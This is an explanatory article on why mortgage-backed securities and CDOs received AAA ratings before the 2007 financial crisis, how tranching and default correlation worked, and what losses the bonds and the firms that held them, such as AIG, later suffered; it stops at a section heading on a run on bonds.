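# AAA-rated mortgage securities before the 2007 financial crisis: what the ratings missed and why

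## What did a AAA rating promise, and how could risky mortgages earn one?

A credit rating is a grade, such as AAA or BBB, that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt as agreed. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Between 2000 and 2007 they gave their top grade, AAA, to trillions of dollars of bonds whose payments came from American home loans, many of them made to people with poor credit. After house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the agencies downgraded most of these bonds.

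The bonds are called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). An investment bank buys several thousand home loans, places them in a trust, and sells bonds that entitle their holders to the interest and principal the homeowners pay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many of these bonds, so their investors face little risk from defaults. The bonds that caused the trouble had no such guarantee. Some were backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit records. Others were backed by prime "jumbo" loans, which went to borrowers with good credit but were too large for Fannie and Freddie. Alt-A loans fell in between, often with little proof of the borrower's income. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) report in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that sales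 of subprime securities rose from $87 billion in 2001 to $449 billion in 2006, and sales of Alt-A securities from $11 billion to $366 billion. By 2006 the market for RMBS without a guarantee had outgrown the guaranteed market.

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities from 2000 to 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. About 90 percent of that sum received Moody's top grade, Aaa. In the same years Moody's rated $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of other bonds, and 84 percent of that was also Aaa. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites a count by Fitch in which roughly 60 percent of all structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent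 of corporate issues.

### What the letters measured

S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B and on down to C, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, with the numbers 1 to 3 in place of the signs. Bonds rated BBB− (Baa3) or higher are investment grade. Lower-rated bonds are speculative grade, or junk.

The agencies used similar letters to measure somewhat different things. S&P rated the probability of default, meaning the chance that a bond would fail to pay what it owed, whatever the size of the shortfall. Fitch also used default probability, although Ashcraft and Schuermann note that it made some allowance for recoveries when it rated securitizations. Moody's aimed to measure expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the investment lost in a default. If a bond has a 1 percent chance of default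 and investors would lose half their money if it defaulted, its expected loss is 0.5 percent. Moody's five-year benchmark for Aaa was an expected loss of 0.0016 percent, or $16 on an investment of $1 million.

Ashcraft and Schuermann call the difference between the two measures modest at best for ordinary company debt, because so little data existed on what lenders lose after a default. The difference can matter more for bonds that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose the losses in a pool wipe out a small bond and cost the holders of a very large one just one dollar in a thousand. Both bonds have failed equally under a default measure, but they score very differently under an expected-loss measure.

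Fitch estimated default probabilities from the history of corporate bonds and used them in its model for rating CDOs. Coval and colleagues reproduce these estimates, some of which appear here.

| Fitch rating | Moody's equivalent | Chance of default within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | 0.19% |
| AA | Aa2 | 0.89% |
| A | A2 | 1.85% |
| BBB | Baa2 | 3.74% |
| BBB− | Baa3 | 7.26% |
| BB | Ba2 | 13.53% |
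| B | B2 | 27.67% |

The investment-grade half of the scale has ten steps, which all fit between default rates of 0.02 and 0.75 percent a year. To place a bond on the right step, an analyst has to estimate its default risk with what Coval and colleagues call "a striking degree of precision". Checking that estimate afterwards is even harder. Moody's reported that 0.073 percent of investment-grade issuers defaulted in an average year from 1983 to 2006, or about seven in 10,000. If eleven default in some year, the ratings may have been too generous, or the extra defaults may have been bad luck. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that it is rarely possible to tell which from the data.

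The Aaa loss benchmark was a modelling target that could not be tested against the historical record, because so few Aaa bonds had defaulted. In Moody's record, 0.078 percent of Aaa corporate bonds defaulted within five years. To keep the average loss down to the benchmark of 0.0016 percent, holders of the defaulted bonds would have had to recover about 98 cents on the dollar. This mismatch does not prove the benchmark wrong, since the 0.078 percent figure is based on so few defaults.

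The rating agencies described ratings as opinions about credit risk, not advice to buy or sell. They stressed that the scale ranked bonds from safer to riskier without giving each an exact probability of default. They also wanted a grade to hold through both recessions and booms. S&P went further, telling investors in 2007 that its ratings were a "uniform measure of credit quality globally and across all types of debt instruments", so a AAA securitization ought to be as sound as a AAA company.

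That was a strong claim, because companies and mortgage pools have little in common. A company in trouble can change its strategy or raise new money from shareholders, but a mortgage pool is fixed on the day the deal closes, and nobody expects the bank that arranged it to put in more cash. A company's rating depends largely on its own strengths and weaknesses, whereas the performance of a large mortgage pool depends on the economy, because individual households' misfortunes average out.

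### From a pool of loans to a ladder of bonds

The oldest way to turn mortgages into securities is the pass-through, in which every investor owns the same kind of bond and receives a proportional share of the homeowners' payments. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) dates such deals to the 1970s, when government-backed bodies began to issue them. Pooling spreads the loss from any single default across all the investors, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. A pass-through bond backed by subprime loans therefore has about the same credit quality as the average subprime loan, and without a guarantee it could not earn a rating close to AAA.

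In the securities of the 2000s, the bank also divided the claim on the pool into tranches, slices ranked by the order in which they took losses. Homeowners' payments went to the top tranche first, then to the next one down, and so on. When a foreclosed house sold for less than the debt on it, the bottom tranche absorbed the shortfall. Losses reached the next tranche up only after the bottom one had nothing left.

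The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff described a typical subprime deal as 80 percent AAA, 15 percent AA and A, 3 percent BBB and 2 percent below that. On a pool of $1 billion, the first $20 million of losses wipes out the bottom layer, and the next $30 million wipes out the BBB tranches. The AA and A tranches absorb another $150 million before holders of the $800 million in AAA bonds lose anything. A tranche's credit support is the share of the pool that can be lost before that tranche takes losses, which is 20 percent for these AAA bonds.

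Ashcraft and Schuermann examine GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, which in mid-2006 issued bonds backed by about $881 million of subprime loans from the lender New Century. S&P and Moody's agreed on the rating of every tranche.

| S&P rating | Share of the pool | Credit support of the lowest tranche in the group | Interest above LIBOR, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 79.35% | 20.65% | 0.07 to 0.24 |
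| AA+ to AA− | 9.20% | 11.45% | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| A+ to A− | 4.90% | 6.55% | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 3.45% | 3.10% | 0.90 to 2.05 |
| BB+ and BB | 1.70% | 1.40% | 2.50 |
| No rating | 1.40% | none | leftover cash |

LIBOR was the benchmark rate for loans between banks. The last row of the table is a cushion called overcollateralization. The loans in the trust added up to 1.4 percent more than the bonds issued against them. The three BBB tranches together covered only losses between 3.10 and 6.55 percent of the pool, so if the loss forecast was off by a fairly small amount, a BBB bond that was expected to lose nothing could become worthless.

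Interest from the mortgages added to the protection that credit support gave the AAA holders. The New Century borrowers paid an average of 8.30 percent, of which 2.11 percent a year remained after the bondholders' interest, the fees for collecting payments and the cost of a hedge against changes in interest rates. This excess spread, more than $18 million a year at the start, covered losses before any tranche had to. The deal also sent all repayments of principal to the AAA holders for roughly the first three years. As their bonds shrank, the layers beneath made up a growing share of what was left, and by August 2007 the credit support of the AAA tranches had risen to 28.49 percent.

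Whether losses reach the AAA securities in such a structure depends on how many borrowers default and how much the lender recovers from each. If the lender recovers 50 percent, the pool loses half of each foreclosed loan, so credit support of 20 percent lasts until 40 percent of borrowers, weighted by loan size, have gone through foreclosure. This limit equals the credit support divided by the share lost on each bad loan. If foreclosed houses bring in only 40 percent of the debt, the limit drops to one borrower in three. Both limits leave out excess spread, so the real protection was somewhat greater. Rating agencies could therefore give AAA ratings to securities backed by subprime loans while expecting many borrowers to default, as long as they believed that fewer than about four in ten would lose their homes.

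### Two bonds and the question of correlation

Whether that belief was reasonable depends on how much defaults tend to happen together, which hardly matters when rating a single company. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds. Each pays $1 unless it defaults, in which case it pays nothing, and each has a 10 percent chance of default. A banker pools them and issues two new claims of $1 each. The junior claim takes the first dollar of loss, so it pays only if neither bond defaults. The senior claim pays unless both bonds default.

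If the two bonds default independently, the chance that both default is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, so the senior claim is one-tenth as likely to fail as either bond. If they always default together, the senior claim fails 10 percent of the time and is no safer than either bond.

Most real cases lie between those extremes. Economists describe them by the default correlation, the degree to which one default makes another more likely, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ the correlation, then

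chance that both default = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If p is 10 percent, this equals 1 percent plus 9 percent times ρ. The senior claim's risk is 1 percent with no correlation, 2.8 percent with a correlation of 0.2, and 5.5 percent with a correlation of 0.5.

The junior claim gets safer as the correlation rises. Its chance of default is 19 percent when the bonds are independent, 17.2 percent at a correlation of 0.2, and 10 percent when the bonds always default together. The two claims' chances of default always add up to 20 percent, as the original bonds' do. Tranching divides the pool's risk among investors without reducing it, and a higher correlation shifts some of that risk from the junior investors to the senior ones. An analyst who judges each bond correctly but underestimates the correlation will therefore rate the senior claim too highly, even though the estimate of the pool's average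 loss is right.

Larger pools make the effect stronger. With three independent bonds and three claims, Coval and colleagues calculate default chances of 27.1 percent for the bottom claim, 2.8 percent for the middle one and 0.1 percent for the top one, so two-thirds of the money is now in claims safer than the bonds. A mortgage pool has thousands of loans. If 2,000 loans of equal size each had a 10 percent chance of default and failed independently, the share in default would almost always be between 8 and 12 percent. A share of 40 percent would require a cause that affects most borrowers at once, such as a deep recession or a nationwide fall in house prices. Economists call this systematic risk, and pooling more loans does not remove it.

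Tranches could themselves be pooled and divided into new tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report (2011) traces the CDO to the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert, which assembled the first rated one from the junk bonds of different companies. In the 2000s, bankers did the same with mortgage securities. They bought about a hundred of the thin lower-rated tranches, mostly BBB, from as many different RMBS deals, pooled them, and issued new tranches, a large share of them rated AAA. In the two-bond example, the junior claim has a 19 percent chance of default, which makes it hard to sell to a cautious investor. If it is pooled with an identical junior claim on two other bonds and the pool is divided again, the new senior claim has only a 3.6 percent chance of default, which makes it safer than the original bonds. That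 figure holds only if the two pairs of bonds fail independently. If they fail together, the new senior claim has the same 19 percent chance of default as the junior claims. The CDO's AAA rating therefore depended on the analysts' estimate of how BBB tranches from different deals would behave in the same bad year.

### Why the label mattered

Private companies' ratings had this much influence partly because governments had written them into law. American regulators began to use ratings in the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission created the status of "Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization" for agencies whose ratings would count under its rules, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch all received it. From then on, a rating could determine which securities an institution was allowed to own and how much it cost to own them.

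Ratings affected banks through capital rules. Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders. It absorbs the bank's losses and costs more than borrowed money. Under a rule US regulators adopted in 2001, a bank needed five times as much capital for a BBB mortgage security as for a AAA one. Insurers and securities dealers had their own rating-based requirements, and pension funds' guidelines often limited or prohibited speculative-grade debt.

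Tranching let investors under such limits invest indirectly in loans they could not buy themselves. Benmelech and Dlugosz give the example of a fund that may hold only investment-grade securities. It cannot buy a B-rated company loan, but it can buy a AAA bond backed entirely by B-rated loans, and that bond will pay more interest than a AAA corporate bond.

Regulation explains why issuers wanted high ratings, but Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that it explains why issuers wanted AAA in particular. Issuers typically structured 70 to 85 percent of a deal as AAA and only a little as AA, although in Fitch's historical data the default risk of the two grades differed by just 0.07 percentage points a year. Money market funds, which must hold very safe assets, could legally have bought AA bonds too. Basel II, the international agreement that tied banks' capital requirements more closely to ratings,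 did not yet apply to American banks in mid-2008.

Another explanation is that a bank knows more about its loans than the buyers do, so buyers who suspect they are getting the worst ones will demand a discount. The bank can avoid that discount by selling a tranche so well protected that the quality of the loans hardly matters. But this reasoning, too, implies that buyers would be nearly as happy with AA as with AAA.

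Benmelech and Dlugosz find a psychological explanation more promising. They propose that many investors sorted bonds into mental categories and counted only AAA bonds as riskless, so issuers supplied what those investors asked for. The evidence is indirect, mainly that CDOs had such similar structures, which suggests that bankers were building them to a standard specification.

The issuers who needed the rating also paid for it. The agencies made their money from investor subscriptions until about 1970, when Moody's and Fitch began charging issuers. S&P followed a few years later. A common explanation is that cheap photocopying had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without subscribing. Under this issuer-pays model, the seller of a bond chooses the agency that rates it. Structured products brought in higher fees than corporate bonds. Ashcraft and Schuermann cite S&P fees of up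 to 0.12 percent of a structured deal's value, compared with at most 0.0425 percent for corporate debt. At the top rate, a deal the size of the New Century one would have earned an agency about $1 million.

Few buyers rated the securities themselves instead of relying on the agencies. Senator Carl Levin argued in his opening statement at an April 2010 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the banks would have struggled to sell such securities without ratings, because each buyer would have had to analyse them alone. The final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a position of many billions of dollars in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Buyers had data they could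 have used to assess the securities themselves. Issuers disclosed the borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loans relative to the value of the houses, and whether anyone had checked the borrowers' incomes. After the sale, they also published monthly payment figures for every loan.

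## How much did the AAA securities lose, and who bore the losses?

Most AAA mortgage securities from the last years of the boom lost their rating, but by the end of 2013 their holders had lost only a few cents on the dollar. Holders of AAA tranches of CDOs lost far more. Many of them were the banks and insurers that had assembled or guaranteed the CDOs, and some of those firms needed government rescues.

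### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

After American house prices peaked in 2006, homeowners who had planned to refinance found it harder to do so. By January 2007 nearly 10 percent of subprime loans were behind on payments, up 68 percent in a year. By late February, 22 subprime lenders had closed, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In the first half of 2007, Moody's downgraded about 480 RMBS and S&P downgraded 739, spread over many days. Both agencies kept rating new deals. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new RMBS ratings, almost as many as in an average month that spring.

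The mass downgrades began on 10 July 2007, when Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities and put another 32 under review, together originally worth $5.2 billion. The same day, S&P placed 612 securities, originally worth $7.35 billion, on credit watch, a warning that a downgrade may follow. Two days later it downgraded 498 of them. The July downgrades probably fell mostly on the thin lower tranches, because the securities on both lists averaged about $12 million. A single BBB tranche in the New Century deal was about that size, while the AAA tranches there totaled roughly $700 million.

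The downgrades then spread to CDOs and to more senior tranches. By the end of July, S&P had downgraded over 1,000 RMBS and nearly 100 CDO securities. Moody's downgraded more than 270 CDO securities, originally worth $10 billion, in October and another $14 billion of them in December. In all of 2007, Moody's lowered 8,725 ratings and raised 1,954. On 30 January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 subprime RMBS, originally worth $270 billion, and more than 1,900 CDO securities, originally worth $264 billion. The RMBS averaged about $42 million each, which suggests that S&P had by then reached many of the larger senior tranches.

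Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, across all kinds of structured finance. Nearly a third of them had AAA ratings, and 64 percent of the downgrades involved securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans. Downgrades also grew deeper, from an average of 2.5 steps on the rating scale in 2006 to 4.7 in 2007 and 5.6 in the first nine months of 2008.

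Some AAA ratings lasted only months. In April 2007 Moody's and S&P gave their top grade to three tranches of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a deal of about $1.5 billion. Six months later most of the deal's tranches were junk, and in 2008 the AAA securities became worthless. In July 2007, the month the mass downgrades began, Moody's gave Aaa ratings to seven tranches of another CDO, Delphinus 2007-1. Those seven tranches were also junk by the end of 2008. In August 2007 Eric Kolchinsky, a managing director in Moody's CDO group, warned his superiors that "we are already putting deals closed in the spring on watch for downgrade". He told them Moody's could not go on rating new CDOs as it had before.

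The Senate subcommittee concluded that the mass downgrades were perhaps more responsible than any other single event for immediately triggering the financial crisis. Investors whose rules required investment-grade bonds had to sell, and new deals could not find buyers. In a statement quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, S&P replied that its downgrades reflected the deterioration in credit quality and did not cause it. The timing partly supports S&P, because subprime lenders had begun to fail in December 2006, before the mass downgrades. But even an accurate downgrade could do further damage if contracts and regulations depended on the rating.

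### Lower ratings and missed payments

A downgrade is a lowered opinion of a security's credit quality, while an impairment is a failure to pay what was promised. According to figures from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, by 2010 Moody's had downgraded about 80 percent of the 2006 RMBS tranches it had originally rated Aaa, but just under 10 percent had become impaired. Among Aaa CDO tranches issued the same year, Moody's had downgraded over 90 percent, and over 80 percent had become impaired.

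The Senate subcommittee used data from BlackRock Solutions, part of the asset manager BlackRock, to show how much of the original AAA debt had fallen below investment grade by February 2010. An adjustable-rate mortgage (ARM) has an interest rate that changes over time. An option ARM also lets the borrower choose how much to pay each month, sometimes less than the interest due.

| Type of loan | Issued in 2004 | Issued in 2005 | Issued in 2006 | Issued in 2007 |
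|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime, fixed rate | 3% | 39% | 81% | 92% |
| Prime ARM | 9% | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| Alt-A, fixed rate | 10% | 73% | 96% | 98% |
| Alt-A ARM | 17% | 81% | 98% | 96% |
| Option ARM | 50% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Subprime | 11% | 53% | 93% | 91% |

A bond's year of issue mattered more than the type of loan behind it. By 2010 the agencies had downgraded nearly all the AAA bonds issued in 2006 and 2007 to junk, including those backed by prime loans. Among bonds issued in 2007, those backed by subprime loans had a slightly better record than those backed by fixed-rate prime loans.

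### What the bonds had lost by the end of 2013

These ratings were still forecasts of losses. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) measured the actual losses in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*. They started with a trade publication's list of 2,824 deals from 2006 to 2012, looked up each one on Bloomberg, a financial data service, and then searched for earlier deals from the same managers. Their database covers 8,615 deals and 143,232 securities issued between 1987 and 2013, with a face value of $5.8 trillion. For each security, they collected monthly interest and principal payments and monthly losses. They could check their coverage only for 2006 to 2012, when it was about 96 percent of the market by value.

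The paper's loss figures cover only securities issued up to 2008, which had an original value of almost $5 trillion. By December 2013 these had lost $314 billion, or 6.3 percent. The paper also gives a total of less than $350 billion, which was under 2.5 percent of a year's US GDP. AAA bonds made up $4.4 trillion of the original value and had lost $95 billion, or 2.2 percent (the abstract gives 2.3 percent). AA bonds lost 33 percent, A bonds 39 percent, BBB bonds 47 percent and speculative-grade bonds 53 percent. Bonds rated below AAA made up about 11 percent of the market but took about 70 percent of the losses, which is roughly how the tranches were designed to work.

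Ospina and Uhlig's most surprising result was that subprime AAA bonds lost only 0.42 percent, less than AAA bonds backed by better loans. A possible explanation is the share of each market segment that was rated below AAA and would absorb losses first. The third column below, calculated from their data, shows this share.

| Type of loan | Loss on all bonds | Share of bonds rated below AAA | Loss on AAA bonds |
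|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 3.0% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Alt-A | 10.9% | 9% | 6.5% |
| Subprime | 10.0% | 18% | 0.4% |

Subprime and Alt-A bonds lost about the same amount overall, but the subprime AAA tranches had twice as much protection beneath them. The rating agencies had required more protection for subprime loans, which they knew to be risky, than for Alt-A loans, which turned out nearly as bad. AAA losses for the three loan types add up to $98 billion, slightly more than the $95 billion for all AAA bonds, even though the three types cover only about three-quarters of those bonds. The difference is too small to affect how the loan types rank.

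Losses also depended on when a bond was issued. AAA bonds issued before 2003 lost 0.02 percent, those issued from 2003 to 2005 lost 0.34 percent, and those issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8 percent. Within that last group, Alt-A AAA bonds lost 9.5 percent, prime 2.6 percent and subprime 0.7 percent. The lower subprime tranches from those years lost nearly all their value, with BBB bonds losing about 87 percent.

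The later bonds may have done worse because the agencies had become more lenient, or because the loans behind them dated from the peak of house prices. To separate these explanations, Ospina and Uhlig compared securities whose loans came from different states. An extra 1 percent fall in local house prices between 2006 and 2009 was associated with extra losses of 0.53 percent of a bond's principal, while an extra 1 percent rise between 2000 and 2006 was associated with losses 0.18 percent lower. A bond issued in 2006 came after most of the rise and was exposed to the whole fall. Even after allowing for house prices, later bonds did worse than earlier ones, and Ospina and Uhlig cautiously accept that rating standards had slipped.

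Most of the securities lost either very little or almost everything, which the averages don't show. Weighted by value, about 65 percent of all the securities lost less than 5 percent, and nearly 20 percent lost more than 95 percent. The pattern was milder among AAA bonds. Most lost little or nothing, but more were almost wiped out than lost between 40 and 80 percent. A broad selection of AAA bonds was a poor investment, but an investor who had put everything into one 2006 Alt-A deal might have had a disaster.

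Ospina and Uhlig also calculated investors' annual returns, using the interest rate at which a bond's discounted payments add up to its original price. AAA bonds as a group returned between 2.4 and 3.3 percent a year, depending on whether the principal still outstanding in 2013 was worth 80, 90 or 100 percent of its face value. Ten-year US government bonds yielded between 3 and 4 percent in 2008. Subprime AAA bonds returned only 1.6 to 2.6 percent despite their small losses, because almost 90 percent of subprime bonds paid a floating rate and short-term interest rates had collapsed. BBB bonds returned about minus 13 percent a year.

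### How modest was the misrating?

Ospina and Uhlig concluded from two tests that "the misrating for AAA securities was modest". In the first, they gave each bond the rating that its actual loss would have earned on Moody's table of expected losses, using a horizon of six to ten years depending on the bond's age. About 75 percent of AAA bonds had losses small enough to still deserve AAA. A large share of the bonds originally rated A or lower had been rated too high.

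The second test is whether other information available at the time would have ranked the bonds better than the ratings did. Ospina and Uhlig chose a loss threshold, such as 10 percent of principal, and calculated how often losses on AA bonds had exceeded it. They then predicted the same risk for each AAA bond from characteristics such as the borrowers' credit scores and the size of the loans relative to house values. They counted a "rating reversal" whenever a AAA bond's predicted risk was higher than the AA average.

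If any loss counts, between 40 and 50 percent of AAA bonds looked riskier than the average AA bond (the paper's text and its table differ). By number of bonds, 28 percent of AAA securities had suffered some loss, compared with 16 percent of AA securities. A AAA tranche cannot normally take losses before the AA tranche of the same deal, so this result must come from differences between deals. But most of the losses on AAA bonds were small. If only losses above 10 percent count, 1 to 3 percent of AAA bonds looked riskier than the average AA bond. The lower grades did badly at any loss threshold. Even at 10 percent, more than 70 percent of AA bonds looked riskier than the average A bond.

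This test favors the agencies' critics in one respect, because Ospina and Uhlig weighted each characteristic using the actual losses, which no analyst could have known in 2006. But it checks only whether AAA bonds were safer than AA bonds, a much weaker claim than the agencies had made for them. Moody's benchmark for Aaa was an expected loss of 0.0055 percent over ten years. The actual loss of 2.2 percent was 400 times that, and even the subprime AAA bonds lost 76 times the benchmark.

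Ospina and Uhlig acknowledge that a loss of that size would be more typical of a BBB bond, and write that they called the performance "ok" only in comparison with the popular account of the crisis. They also point out that we have observed only one of many possible outcomes. A rating is a forecast across all of them, so a correctly rated bond can still do badly in a rare disaster.

Whether AAA bonds met Moody's benchmark for expected loss depends on how likely a crash like that of 2008 was. Suppose the bonds lose 2.2 percent in such a crash and nothing otherwise. Their expected loss is then 2.2 percent multiplied by the probability of the crash, which equals the benchmark if that probability is 0.25 percent, or one in 400. For the AAA bonds of 2006 to 2008, which lost 4.8 percent, the probability would have to be about one in 880. For subprime AAA bonds as a whole, it could be as high as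 one in 76. An analyst who thought there was a 1 percent chance of such a crash could therefore have defended Aaa ratings for the average subprime bond, but not for the average prime or Alt-A bond. On Moody's own scale, the misrating was modest only for subprime bonds with thick cushions against losses, unless a nationwide housing crash was extremely unlikely.

The study also leaves out CDOs. Ospina and Uhlig argue that a CDO only passes on losses from the RMBS it contains, so including both would count the same losses twice. That is a good reason to exclude CDOs from the total, but it is less persuasive when judging the agencies, which had also rated most CDO debt AAA. Ospina and Uhlig's conclusion that misrating was modest applies only to RMBS, and they accept that losses on AAA CDO tranches were large and that the agencies may have failed to assess the risk of those tranches.

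The outcome also does not show what would have happened without help. Interest rates stayed very low, the government spent heavily to support the economy, and mortgage companies changed the terms of some loans so that borrowers could keep paying. These measures, which rating agencies could hardly have relied on in 2006, probably reduced losses on AAA bonds, but Ospina and Uhlig do not estimate by how much.

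Many of the loans still had years to run at the end of 2013. Ospina and Uhlig expected the final losses to be somewhat but not substantially higher, because the lower-rated bonds still provided $341 billion of protection, more than all the losses of the previous six years. But this total overstates how well the AAA bonds were protected, because the lower-rated bonds in one deal cannot absorb losses in another, and losses were concentrated in a minority of bonds.

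Data that run slightly later suggest that losses on senior bonds can arrive slowly. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) tracks the mortgage securities that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took over from the insurer AIG through a company called Maiden Lane II. These securities had lost only 0.04 percent of their original value in December 2008, 1.8 percent by the time the New York Fed sold them, mostly in 2011 and 2012, and 5.1 percent by October 2014, when about a third of the principal was still outstanding. Most of the losses came after 2011. The securities were probably among the worst that AIG had owned, so the 5.1 percent is a poor guide to how much the average bond lost.

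The study prompted a short debate on the website of Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. In a 2014 article, Gelman and Eric Loken had compared weak scientific findings to AAA subprime bonds, and Ospina and Uhlig quoted the passage as an example of the popular account. In *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), Gelman conceded that if the new figures were right, he and Loken had been wrong to use these bonds as an example of a bad bet.

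Several of his readers were less willing to concede. One argued that the verdict depends on the date, since prospects looked good in 2007, bad in 2009 and good again in 2013. Another observed that the recovery had come just in time to stop losses from reaching the AAA layers, and that in 2009 nobody could be sure it would. A third replied that this concerned market prices, not credit losses. A later commenter argued that most American mortgages are paid off or refinanced within about six years, and that less than 35 percent of the original pools remained by 2013. The commenter gave no source for that figure, but repayment does limit how much further losses could grow.

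Two accounts of the study misstate its loss figures. Gelman gave 2.2 percent as the loss on prime AAA bonds, but that is the loss on all AAA bonds, and the prime figure is 1.3 percent. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), gives 2.3 percent as the loss on AAA bonds issued from 2006 to 2008, less than half the study's figure.

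### The banks and insurers that held the CDOs

Ospina and Uhlig challenge economists to explain how AAA mortgage bonds could have damaged the world's largest financial firms when the bonds lost so little. Part of the answer is that the largest investors in subprime securities were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which already had close ties to the government. Gerardi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimates in the presentation *GSEs and Suprime MBS* (2016) that the two companies bought about 30 percent of all subprime securities and almost 40 percent of the AAA ones.

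The lower tranches, which took most of the losses, had gone largely into CDOs. The biggest losers on the CDOs were the firms that arranged them, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and the insurers that guaranteed them, such as AIG, Ambac and MBIA. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, these firms had believed their own models and kept the "super-senior" tranches, which ranked above the ordinary AAA ones.

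Benmelech and Dlugosz collected the write-downs that financial institutions had announced by January 2009. A write-down is a reduction in the value a firm reports for an asset, and it can happen long before the asset misses a payment.

| Institution | Write-downs on CDOs of asset-backed securities ($ billion) | All crisis-related write-downs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 34.1 | 55.4 |
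| AIG | 33.2 | 66.9 |
| Merrill Lynch | 26.1 | 55.1 |
| UBS | 21.9 | 37.8 |
| Ambac | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Bank of America | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 7.8 | 17.4 |
| All institutions in the survey | 218.2 | 520.1 |

CDOs accounted for 42 percent of all write-downs, compared with 16 percent for RMBS held directly. Four firms took more than half of the CDO write-downs. Though small relative to the world economy, these amounts were large relative to the firms' capital. Merrill Lynch wrote down $26 billion, and its shareholders' equity was $38 billion in the third quarter of 2008.

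### How falling prices became demands for cash

A firm could run out of money before most of its mortgage investments had missed a payment, as AIG did. Its financial products division had sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss if a bond defaults. At the end of 2007 AIG had sold $527 billion of this protection, including $78 billion on CDOs backed by mortgages and other debts. Its executives described the securities it had covered as "money good", meaning they would eventually pay in full whatever their current price.

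Many of AIG's contracts required it to hand over cash as collateral when the market value of an insured CDO fell by more than a set threshold, before the eventual losses were known. McDonald and Paulson report that Goldman Sachs could demand collateral after a fall of 4 percent, as long as AIG had a rating in the AA range. They report that Société Générale's threshold was 8 percent, and that it shrank if the agencies downgraded either AIG or the CDO. If a CDO worth $1 billion fell by 7 percent, AIG would owe nothing under an 8 percent threshold, but would have to post $70 million in collateral at once if a downgrade removed the threshold.

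By 12 September 2008 the banks had demanded $23.4 billion in collateral, and AIG had paid $18.9 billion of it. On 15 September all three agencies downgraded AIG to below AA−. The demands rose by $8.6 billion that day, and the amount AIG had yet to pay rose from $4.5 billion to $12.4 billion. Société Générale's demand went from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion.

AIG's securities lending also drained its cash, separately from its swaps. Its life insurance companies lent out their corporate bonds in return for cash, mostly for a month at a time. AIG was supposed to keep this cash safe and available, because the borrowers could return the bonds and ask for it back. By the end of 2007, it had put 65 percent of the money into securities that depended on house prices or mortgage defaults. When borrowers grew nervous about AIG and asked for their cash, AIG could not sell the mortgage bonds at an acceptable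 price. It had to pay out $5.2 billion on 15 September 2008 alone.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave AIG a loan the next day, and the government assistance available to the company eventually reached $182 billion. McDonald and Paulson put AIG's losses on securities lending at about $21 billion. Without the rescue money, eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative capital.

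The New York Fed also paid 47 percent of face value for the CDOs that AIG had insured, and about half of face value for the mortgage securities in AIG's lending business. It later sold both groups for a combined gain of $9.5 billion, so AIG's executives were partly right that prices in late 2008 were too low. They were wrong that the investments were "money good", because by October 2014 the insured CDOs had lost an estimated 12 percent of their original value, and 59 percent of them had suffered some loss.

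AIG's failure could have spread losses to other firms by forcing banks to sell assets. The six banks with the largest unpaid claims on AIG's swaps were owed about $10 billion, which they could have absorbed. But banks fund most of their assets with debt, so when they lose equity, they have too much debt relative to what remains. Société Générale had $1,694 billion in assets and $56 billion in equity. A loss of $4.2 billion would have cost it 7.6 percent of that equity, and to restore its ratio of debt to equity, it would have had to sell 7.6 percent of its assets, or $128 billion. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the six banks together would have needed to sell $312 billion. Those sales would have pushed prices down further and caused losses at firms that had never dealt with AIG.

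### A run on bonds that served as money

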